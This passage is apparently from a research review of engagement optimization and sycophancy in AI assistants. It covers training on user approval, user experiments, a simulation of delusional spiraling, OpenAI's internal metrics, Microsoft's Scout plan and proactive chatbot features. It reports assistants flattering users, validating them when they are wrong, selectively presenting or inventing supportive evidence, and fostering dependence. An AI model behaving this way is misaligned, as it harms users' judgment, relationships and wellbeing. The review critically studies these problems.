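People often talk to a fictional character for company or fun, so longer chats may be part of what they want. Someone asking an assistant about a tax form usually wants to finish quickly. Meta's results with characters are therefore weak evidence of what ChatGPT's developers do, or of how the same training would affect factual answers.

An earlier Meta experiment is more relevant because it used Meta AI, the company's general assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model on predictions of whether users would give a reply a heart. They chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. New users who gave hearts to a 10-point higher share of replies on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

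The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed, gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and compared the three versions on at least a million real prompts each. Hearts increased by 9.7 percent with a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent with a weight of 0.3. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4 and 16 percent respectively, and safety scores fell too. In the paper's introduction, the researchers describe helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent drop. Hearts were very rare, so the 28 percent increase amounted to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

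The assistant became more cheerful, but it also began to say goodbye too early. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so training rewarded farewells. In the version that gave hearts the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent, and the assistant sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta chose hearts partly for their link to retention, but training on them made the assistant more likely to end conversations. Training on approval does not necessarily make chats longer, and a company that wanted longer chats would do better to reward replies that prompt another message.

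Han and colleagues did not look for the selective targeting that Williams and colleagues found, so their results don't show whether it occurs with real users. They found that the model predicting hearts sometimes penalized justified refusals, much as the simulated users had. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People also use general assistants for these purposes, and the character results are most likely to carry over to those uses.

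Han's team added the approval and helpfulness scores together, so a very likable reply could make up for being less useful. They suggest counting approval only when a reply is also highly helpful. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a live test of a related idea at RedNote, a Chinese social network. RedNote's developers trained an AI search tool on several reward scores combined through a gate, which can stop a high score on one quality from making up for a failure on another. Engagement improved, users seemed to rephrase their searches less often, and the developers' measure of bad answers stayed very low. Engagement and quality can therefore improve together, at least in search, where a good answer may bring people back. But a gate would still let flattery through if the judge scoring the replies mistook it for helpfulness.

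### Sycophancy from other stages of training

An assistant can be sycophantic even if its company never trained it on users' approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. They measured whether a model gave up correct answers when challenged, agreed with users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for personal advice. After fine-tuning on sample responses, the models were already at least 92 percent as sycophantic as they were after training on preferences between replies. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

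This suggests that preference training matters less than many researchers had assumed, but it doesn't rule it out as a cause. Many of the sample responses were written by larger models that had been through preference training, so some of the flattery may have come from those models. In all three models' preference data, the preferred replies also tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how preference training can strengthen the tendency. The two papers are compatible because preference training can amplify sycophancy that was already present.

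Yang and colleagues also studied models trained on fixed, published datasets, whereas Meta trained on its own users' reactions and kept updating its character model with new conversations. Their finding matters mainly to outsiders assessing a finished assistant, because it means that a high sycophancy score alone is weak evidence that a company rewarded approval. The sample responses could have caused it. A sharp rise between two versions is better evidence, especially if the company is known to have added a signal based on users' reactions in between.

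## Experiments on how users respond to flattering and engaging assistants

If training on approval makes an assistant flatter people, competition could still correct it, but only if users dislike flattery or notice when it harms them, for example through bad advice. Those users might give the assistant low ratings or switch to a rival, which would give the company a reason to fix it. Several research teams have tested whether users dislike or notice flattery by randomly assigning people to assistants that differ in how much they agree with users or act like a friend.

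### Advice after an argument

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of users' actions. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

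The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being one of these posters and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after approving replies than after disapproving ones.

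| Measure | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the approving model more. They rated its replies more highly and were more likely to come back for them, although those replies made them less willing to apologize.

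The live chats are the best guide to ordinary use, and they had the smallest effects. Their results are harder to interpret because nobody knew who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The researchers asked people right after the chat what they intended to do, but did not check whether they later reconciled.

The experiment also compared two extremes. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained that they told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Someone who prefers the first model to the second might still prefer a balanced adviser to both.

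### Preferences over several weeks

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabeled assistants: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the one that agreed. These participants tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful.

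In a separate trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of these three assistants or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on topics chosen to involve something unwise the user had done or was considering. Compared with people who had the neutral assistant, those with the sycophantic one found it more helpful but were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also came closer to preferring the assistant over friends and family for personal advice.

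However, the sycophantic assistant had no clear effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or their intellectual humility. The fall in social satisfaction was small, and the researchers had preregistered that measure as exploratory.

A larger British trial tested friendliness, which often accompanies flattery but is distinct from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks.

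In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. They did not find these versions more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better after the month.

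Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. About 23 percent of all participants showed that pattern, and the researchers estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more person to show it. This is a problem for training on users' ratings, because companies usually collect ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing.

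### Time spent with ChatGPT

In the best-known trial of time spent with an assistant, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice).

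Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from about 1 to 28 minutes. People who used it longer were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and showed more signs of problematic use. The largest coefficient was for emotional dependence.

These are correlations, even though the researchers adjusted for how people scored at the start. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays.

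People randomly assigned to use the expressive voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.35 for those assigned to text. Because assignment was random, the result suggests that a product's design can raise the time people spend with it, in this case by about 42 percent, though some of the difference may arise because listening takes longer than reading.

Fang and colleagues also found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the voices themselves increased usage, so someone who spent six minutes a day was a typical voice user but an unusually keen text user. A later paper, *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), summarizes the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The trial is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT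 makes people lonely, but it does not support the idea that longer use means people are better off.

### How agreement can lead to false beliefs

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates what the researchers call delusional spiraling, in which someone becomes confident of an outlandish belief through long conversations with a chatbot. Simulation allows researchers to study this process without inducing delusions in volunteers, which would be unethical. The paper cites almost 300 real cases collected by the Human Line Project.

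Their simulated user starts out undecided on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round:

- The user voices one of the two views. The more they believe a view, the more likely they are to voice it.
- The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth.
- An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view the user just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
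- The user, who assumes the chatbot is impartial, updates their belief by the rules of probability.

Each report in favor of a view multiplies the odds of that view by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). A user who starts at even odds becomes 99 percent sure of the false view after hearing 12 more reports for it than against it. Early luck matters a great deal because a user who leans toward the false view voices it more often and receives more support for it.

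The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99 percent sure of the false view. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, users became that sure of it significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but did not end it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which fact to present. When the user voices the false view, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a chatbot that always picks the more agreeable fact will support the false view at that rate, compared with 40 percent for one that picks at random.

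Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to spiral. But when between 10 and 50 percent of its replies were sycophantic, they still spiraled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, the risk fell because heavy flattery was easier to detect.

The simulation shows that false beliefs can grow this way even if the user reasons perfectly and the chatbot never lies, but it can't measure how often this happens to real people. The simulated user never consults a friend or a book and never loses interest, and the exact rates depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues chose to be plausible.

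Real people seem to benefit less from a warning than the simulated users did. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to return to it than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure that they were in the right and about as unwilling to make amends. The trial could have missed a small benefit.

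People can recognize flattery when asked about it. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gave highly sycophantic chatbots much higher sycophancy ratings than less sycophantic ones. Recognizing flattery appears to be a separate skill from discounting the advice that comes with it.

### When flattering advice still helps

The most favorable evidence comes from the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision problems, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

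The models were sycophantic, with about 62 percent of their arguments supporting the user's initial leaning. The conversations still brought people with opposing leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that people would move further apart. Moving closer together is not always an improvement, but people also became more accurate on problems with a correct answer.

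When the researchers instructed the models to be more sycophantic, however, 77 percent of the arguments supported the user and the narrowing almost disappeared, falling to 0.03 standard deviations. Participants found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no increase in sycophancy since 2024. They conclude that the market is not pushing companies to make their models more sycophantic.

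The two experiments had different starting points, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 54.6 percent who chose a sycophantic assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one from which they had deliberately removed validating language. Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to models that were already about as sycophantic as the average commercial one. Both results would make sense if people like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. Similarly, moderately warm versions in the British trial were more popular than either extreme.

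On that reading, users' choices would discourage extreme flattery but give companies little reason to remove the ordinary kind. Even that discouragement is weak, because the extra sycophancy lowered the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again by only 1.5 percentage points, even though it eliminated about 85 percent of the narrowing. A company could easily miss a difference that small or offset it with another improvement. Users in OpenAI's A/B test had also seemed to like the April 2025 update, so the discouragement may not be reliable.

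### What ratings and return visits can show

A defender of ratings could reply that satisfaction is valuable in itself, since someone who feels calmer after a conversation has gained something, and that researchers should be slow to tell adults they are wrong about what helps them. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 people who used assistants for emotional support. Many could not afford therapy or did not want to burden friends, and they valued human-like company that was cheap, immediate and free of judgment. They also described dependence and one-sided validation, and often kept using the assistants because they had few alternatives.

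Assistants can also give good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked models' replies above the top-voted replies on Reddit, and they preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

In the survey that Kirk and colleagues took before their trial, a third of British adults had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. The defender could cite these figures as evidence that most use is practical, and for practical decisions the economists' results are reassuring. But most of the people Vecchione's team interviewed had started with tasks such as work or school assignments and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, longer use was more strongly linked to emotional dependence among people assigned non-personal topics than among those who chose their own.

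These points justify counting satisfaction as one benefit among several, but not treating it as a substitute for measuring the others. In Cheng's live chats, people were more likely to return to the assistant that left them less willing to repair a relationship. With the warning banner, they became less likely to return, but their judgment did not clearly improve. A change in return visits therefore does not show whether users are better off, worse off or unaffected.

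A company could also be misled if it measured success by how often users follow its assistant's advice. In a study of 2,302 people in Britain, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues found that 75 percent of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). In the long run, their well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it.

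## Internal documents and testimony on engagement goals

OpenAI openly tracks how often people return to ChatGPT, although return visits are a poor guide to whether an assistant does people good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that less time in the product was often "a sign it worked." It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because it said this showed ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

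In a statement published on August 4, 2025, about three months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success but kept tracking whether users return. Daily returns can come from someone who spends little time with ChatGPT, asking one quick question every morning, or from someone who feels unable to get through a day without it. OpenAI argued that its goals match its users' goals, since people who get real help will subscribe "for the long haul." That argument depends on people staying for the help rather than the flattery.

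### What the rules for models cover

OpenAI's rules for the model itself are firmer about money. The "No other objectives" section of the October 27, 2025 Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue "revenue or upsell" for the company. The rule has the highest level of authority, so users, developers and OpenAI's own system prompts cannot override it. In one example, a free user who is short of money needs quick coding hints and help with emails, and wonders whether to upgrade. The assistant should say that the free plan may be enough, and "You should definitely upgrade!" would break the rule. The section's list of forbidden goals does not include time spent or return visits, but OpenAI says the list is incomplete.

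OpenAI updated the Spec in December 2025. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* described the same section in broader terms, saying it now included a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site." This is OpenAI's summary and may not match the wording of the rule.

If the summary is accurate, the more important change is that the commitment now covers what OpenAI optimizes for, including the company's own choices. The October rule restricts the goals the assistant pursues, so an assistant could obey it perfectly while the company kept releasing whichever version people returned to most. The new commitment still leaves OpenAI to decide which time is "non-beneficial," and the summary does not mention return visits. OpenAI also notes that the Spec describes the model, not the entire product, and that training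 can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should not foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this is not in the person's genuine interest. They consider reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who wants to become a better programmer may not be. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

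Defining healthy use by what people would endorse on reflection is better than setting a limit on minutes, but it is hard to check. A company can count return visits automatically, while learning what people would endorse requires asking them, probably more than once. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in Claude's use. Askell and Carlsmith call Claude central to the company's commercial success, and that success central to its mission. A model's rules cannot show which usage figures a company's product managers look at, so evidence about those has to come from inside the company.

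### How return visits helped choose an update

The most detailed account of OpenAI's internal metrics is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation from November 2025. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

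In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said on the record that this was "controversial at the time," because staff were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

For that month's GPT-4o update, engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI then tried these on some users in an A/B test. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

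OpenAI had already admitted in its post-mortem that good test results outweighed staff doubts. The Times adds that one of those results was the rate at which users returned daily. This is a target indicator because it concerns how OpenAI chose what to release. It is fairly well supported, since the company and its anonymous employees have different interests but agree on the main events. However, the Times gives no figures for the difference in return rates. Users also preferred HH, so OpenAI might have picked it even without considering return rates.

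The employees described return visits as a way to compare finished versions, and the Times does not report that the visits served as a reward signal. Meta's published work on its characters is a clearer example of a company training a model for engagement.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. When Altman complained that ChatGPT had become too flattering, he was referring to "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. The Times reports that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in math, science and coding. Here the company accepted some flattery to keep a more capable model, which is a different motive from wanting people to come back.

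That spring, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. A person who came back every day to discuss a delusion for hours would have raised the return rate without being counted in any measure of harm.

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. Cases that reporters find cannot show how common such crises are. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million people, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Neither figure shows how many of these people would have been just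 as unwell without ChatGPT. OpenAI made both estimates after releasing GPT-5, so they don't show how common these problems were in the spring.

### A target for daily users

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year. The Times attributes its account to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack.

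A company can reach such a goal in very different ways. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Suppose that they used it on 3.5 days a week on average (an invented figure):

| | Weekly users | Average days of use per week | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 million | 3.5 | 400 million |
| More people | 840 million | 3.5 | 420 million |
| More frequent use | 800 million | 3.675 | 420 million |

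OpenAI could attract more people by advertising in a new country, without changing the model. To bring the same people back more often, it could make ChatGPT better at their work, send them reminders, or make the chatbot's replies more flattering. The goal alone does not show which of these OpenAI tried.

Turley's complaint about the safer version is more telling than the 5 percent figure, because he blamed slow growth partly on the model's behavior. That gave staff a reason to change how it behaved. That month, Altman said OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT more of a friend again. OpenAI also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, although in 2021 it had banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

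These decisions are consistent with a push for growth, but also with a response to complaints from users who missed GPT-4o. GPT-5.2's improved results on emotional reliance would be unexpected if the company had simply sacrificed safety to increase daily use.

The 5 percent goal is consistent with OpenAI's August statement that it watched whether users returned each day. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave the Times the same explanation, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement." But telling staff to raise that number by a deadline goes further than watching it, and encourages them to look for quicker methods than making the product more useful. The memo contained other goals, but the Times describes only this one. The daily-user goal would look much less worrying if one of the others was a limit on sycophancy or emotional reliance.

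Internal OpenAI documents obtained by The Information projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In January 2026, OpenAI announced record numbers of daily and weekly users in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, and attributed the growth to a "flywheel" of computing power, research, products and monetization. The company therefore presents growth in use and income as parts of one plan. This is a sign of commercial pressure, though a fairly ordinary one for a company that sells a consumer product.

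### Microsoft's plan to "make people addicted"

The bluntest wording comes from an internal Microsoft strategy document for Scout, an assistant for the company's Microsoft 365 office software. Scout, announced on June 2, 2026, runs on OpenClaw, a tool for creating AI agents that can send emails and edit calendars on a person's behalf. 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant*, published the same day, revealed that the document laid out a three-phase launch plan, "from addictive app to agentic platform," with "Make people addicted" as the first phase.

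The document used Scout's earlier internal name, ClawPilot. In the first phase, the team was to attract more users and develop a set of skills and tools "that makes people depend on it daily." *In Leaked Document, Microsoft Plots How to Get People "Addicted" to Its AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the document's next sentence: "This is already happening organically." By then, more than 1,000 Microsoft employees were using the tool, including the chief executive, Satya Nadella.

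Two days after the report, Nadella told staff that addiction was "absolutely a non goal" and that whoever was writing and leaking "this nonsense" might want to work elsewhere. A spokesperson told The Information that Scout was meant to give people time back and that Microsoft was not encouraging dependency. 404 Media replied in *Satya Nadella 'Not Sure' Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* that the document named two Microsoft executives as its authors, including Omar Shahine, who leads the Scout project. 404 Media had asked Microsoft about the phrase before publishing, and the company had sent only a link to its announcement.

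Shahine's position makes it hard to dismiss the document as the work of someone without influence. The document was written with an AI tool, which might explain some odd phrasing, but it notes that a human had "verified every sentence." But people in the software business often call a product addictive when they just mean that customers like it. One employee told 404 Media that the language was "very troubling," while another suggested that all major software companies want addictive products.

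Even on the mildest reading of "addicted," the plan aimed to make people depend on Scout daily. The quoted passage proposes to do this with skills and tools that let Scout do more of a person's work. It does not mention training the model to flatter people or drag out conversations. An office worker might gladly depend on Scout as they do on email, though each task they handed over would make it harder to leave. Such dependence fits the early part of platform decay, but it is not evidence that Scout became worse.

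### Former employees and lawsuits

Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI employee who worked on policy research, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Krueger tested how OpenAI's technology responded to questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. The company was then supplying Replika, an app that lets people create AI friends. Some employees thought this was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to use such an app. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. OpenAI staff had therefore discussed emotional dependence years before the April 2025 update, which makes the lack of a release test for it harder to excuse.

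Zoë Hitzig's more recent testimony concerns advertising. She had spent two years at OpenAI, guiding safety policies and helping shape how it built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She resigned on February 9, 2026, the day OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, and explained why two days later in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

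According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, Hitzig argues that basing advertising on what people have told ChatGPT, including their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, creates a serious risk of manipulation. She does not trust OpenAI to keep its promises, which include "answer independence", meaning that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. She accepts that AI models are expensive to run and does not object to all advertising.

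Her work on pricing gives her opinion of OpenAI's incentives some weight, and she published it under her own name, unlike many of the Times's sources. But she left on the day the ad test began, so her essay can only predict how ads will affect ChatGPT. People who resign in protest are also more critical than those who stay, while employees whom a company allows to speak are probably less critical.

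Lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

In a lawsuit, a court can make a company hand over documents it would never publish, and witnesses testify under oath. But the claims in a complaint are only allegations, and plaintiffs choose the most damaging exhibits. An email in which a manager asks for more daily users would add little to what the Times has reported. Records of a release decision would be far more useful, particularly if they showed how much weight a company gave to return visits when a safer version was available.

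## Product features that bring users back

A company can encourage people to return more often by changing the product without changing the model. It can have the assistant message users first, prepare something new for them every morning, or reward them for returning several days in a row. Companies announce most of these features, so outsiders can track them more easily than internal targets. Their purpose is harder to establish, because a notification can be a useful reminder or an attempt to increase usage.

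### What companies added and removed

The table lists such features at OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which makes the assistant Grok. The ChatGPT dates come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

| Feature | Started | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing | September 25, 2025 | OpenAI announced its retirement on June 17, 2026 |
| ChatGPT group chats | November 13, 2025 | No new ones since July 9, 2026; old ones stayed open |
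| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Relaunched June 17, 2026 | Open to free users since August 25, 2026 |
| ChatGPT "dots," agents that work between conversations | September 29, 2026 | Began texting some US subscribers first on October 28, 2026 |
| Meta's AI characters | July 29, 2024 | No new ones since August 10, 2026; old ones still active |
| Follow-up messages from Meta's characters | In testing by July 2025 | Unclear |
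| Meta AI's Discover feed of shared chats | By June 2025 | Unclear |
| Meta AI daily briefings | July 2026 | Rolling out in some countries |
| Grok companions, with relationship levels and streaks | July 2025 | Still present in January 2026 |

Several features that looked designed for frequent use were later dropped or restricted. Pulse lasted about nine months, and OpenAI closed group chats to newcomers after eight months. Meta (2024) invited anyone to create an AI character, but two years later it stopped people from making or editing characters so that it could focus on newer products. These changes are weak evidence of restraint, since companies also drop features that fail to bring people back.

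Assistants that do ongoing work and report on it are taking their place. In July, Meta (2026) introduced a Meta AI briefing that can warn users when two appointments clash. Muse, a more proactive Meta agent, followed in September with a free tier and no ads, though Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI offers dots only on its more expensive plans. Those plans charge a flat fee, so OpenAI gains from dots mainly if they keep subscribers from leaving.

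OpenAI also borrowed smaller ideas from games and social apps. In December 2025 it gave users a personalized review of their year with ChatGPT. Later it offered extra usage of Codex, its coding tool, to subscribers who invited a friend, and it let some users play Snake while they waited for an image.

### Pulse and the morning visit

Pulse did its research overnight. ChatGPT looked through a user's saved memories, past chats and feedback for topics that might interest them, and could also read their Gmail and Google Calendar if they allowed it. In the morning the user received five to ten illustrated cards. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) described each card as "possibly an excuse to begin a conversation." Users could open a card, ask about it, give it a thumbs up or down, or request topics for the next day.

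A feature like Pulse should mainly raise the number of daily users, because people have to open the app to see what is new. Follow-up questions would also add messages. But Pulse was available only on the expensive Pro plan, so it could have done little toward the goal, set in October 2025, of increasing ChatGPT's daily users by 5 percent. It might have mattered later, since OpenAI hoped to offer it to everyone.

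Pulse could give users information they would not have known to ask for. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) quotes a student who had asked about planning time off during a stay in Taiwan and then received advice on when train tickets went on sale. OpenAI chose that example for its launch, so it shows Pulse at its best. The company also reported that many students who tried Pulse found it useful only after they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see.

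OpenAI described Pulse as "meant to work for you, not to keep you scrolling," and the design partly supports this. Pulse showed a limited number of cards, followed by a closing screen that read "That's all for today" but also previewed the next day's topics. Each card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a question about it. This kept unread cards from piling up, but it also gave people a reason to check every morning.

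When OpenAI retired Pulse, it recommended scheduled tasks instead, which let users choose what they get and when. The company said on its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, that proactive features worked best when users could steer them, and it mentioned "strong engagement with tasks" inside Pulse. Free users can now schedule up to three tasks, which makes a daily briefing available to far more people than before, though they have to ask for it.

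### Meta's characters that write first

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for Project Omni, in which Meta and the data-labeling company Alignerr were training customizable characters to send unprompted messages. The stated aim was to provide value for users and improve "re-engagement and user retention," according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*.

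The Decoder reported that a character could send an unprompted message only to a user who had sent at least five messages within 14 days. The character drew on the earlier conversation to write a follow-up in its own style. In one sample, a film-themed character asked whether the user had discovered any new soundtracks and offered suggestions for a movie night. If the user ignored the message, the character could not send another. It also had to stay positive and avoid sensitive subjects unless the user had raised them.

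Five messages can take only a few minutes, so the rule covers people who tried a character once and left. A company that cared about retention would want to win these people back. To find out whether the follow-ups work, Meta would need to withhold them from some eligible users. As a hypothetical example, suppose it sends a follow-up to 50,000 people and none to another 50,000. If 33 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second return within a week, the follow-ups brought back 1,500 people, while 15,000 others in the first group would have returned anyway. Some of the 1,500 may have opened the app only to mute the character.

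How much a message benefits the user depends on its content. A character that helps someone train for a race could usefully ask how Sunday's run went. The film character had nothing new to report and was mostly trying to restart a conversation. Meta also has a financial reason to want that conversation. Fortune (2025) described an October 2025 announcement as the company's first large-scale step toward making AI chats part of its core ad business.

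The limit of one follow-up helps protect users from nagging, but if it applies to each character separately, someone who has chatted with six characters could receive six messages. Being able to block characters also matters. Meta switched off an earlier set of 28 characters at the start of 2025 after a controversy in which some people found they could not block them, according to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*.

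A chatbot that messages people first does not necessarily make them attached to it. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) tested a companion called Lita on nine colleagues at a Japanese company for about a month. Every three minutes, Lita's software checked whether to message each person. It drafted a message from the recent conversation, a remembered fact or a "thought" of its own, and a separate call to the model decided whether to send it. The model was instructed to hold back when in doubt. Afterward, six of the nine described Lita as someone they didn't really know yet, and most would not have missed it. But the participants were IT consultants chatting on a work account, who are very different from lonely people who seek out a companion, so the study provides little evidence about the users most at risk.

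### Grok's affection scores and streaks

xAI's companions are animated characters, such as Ani, a flirtatious anime woman. At launch, subscribers had to enable them in Grok's settings, according to Social Media Today. The user then talks to a character, which responds with speech, movements and expressions, while the app keeps a score of the relationship.

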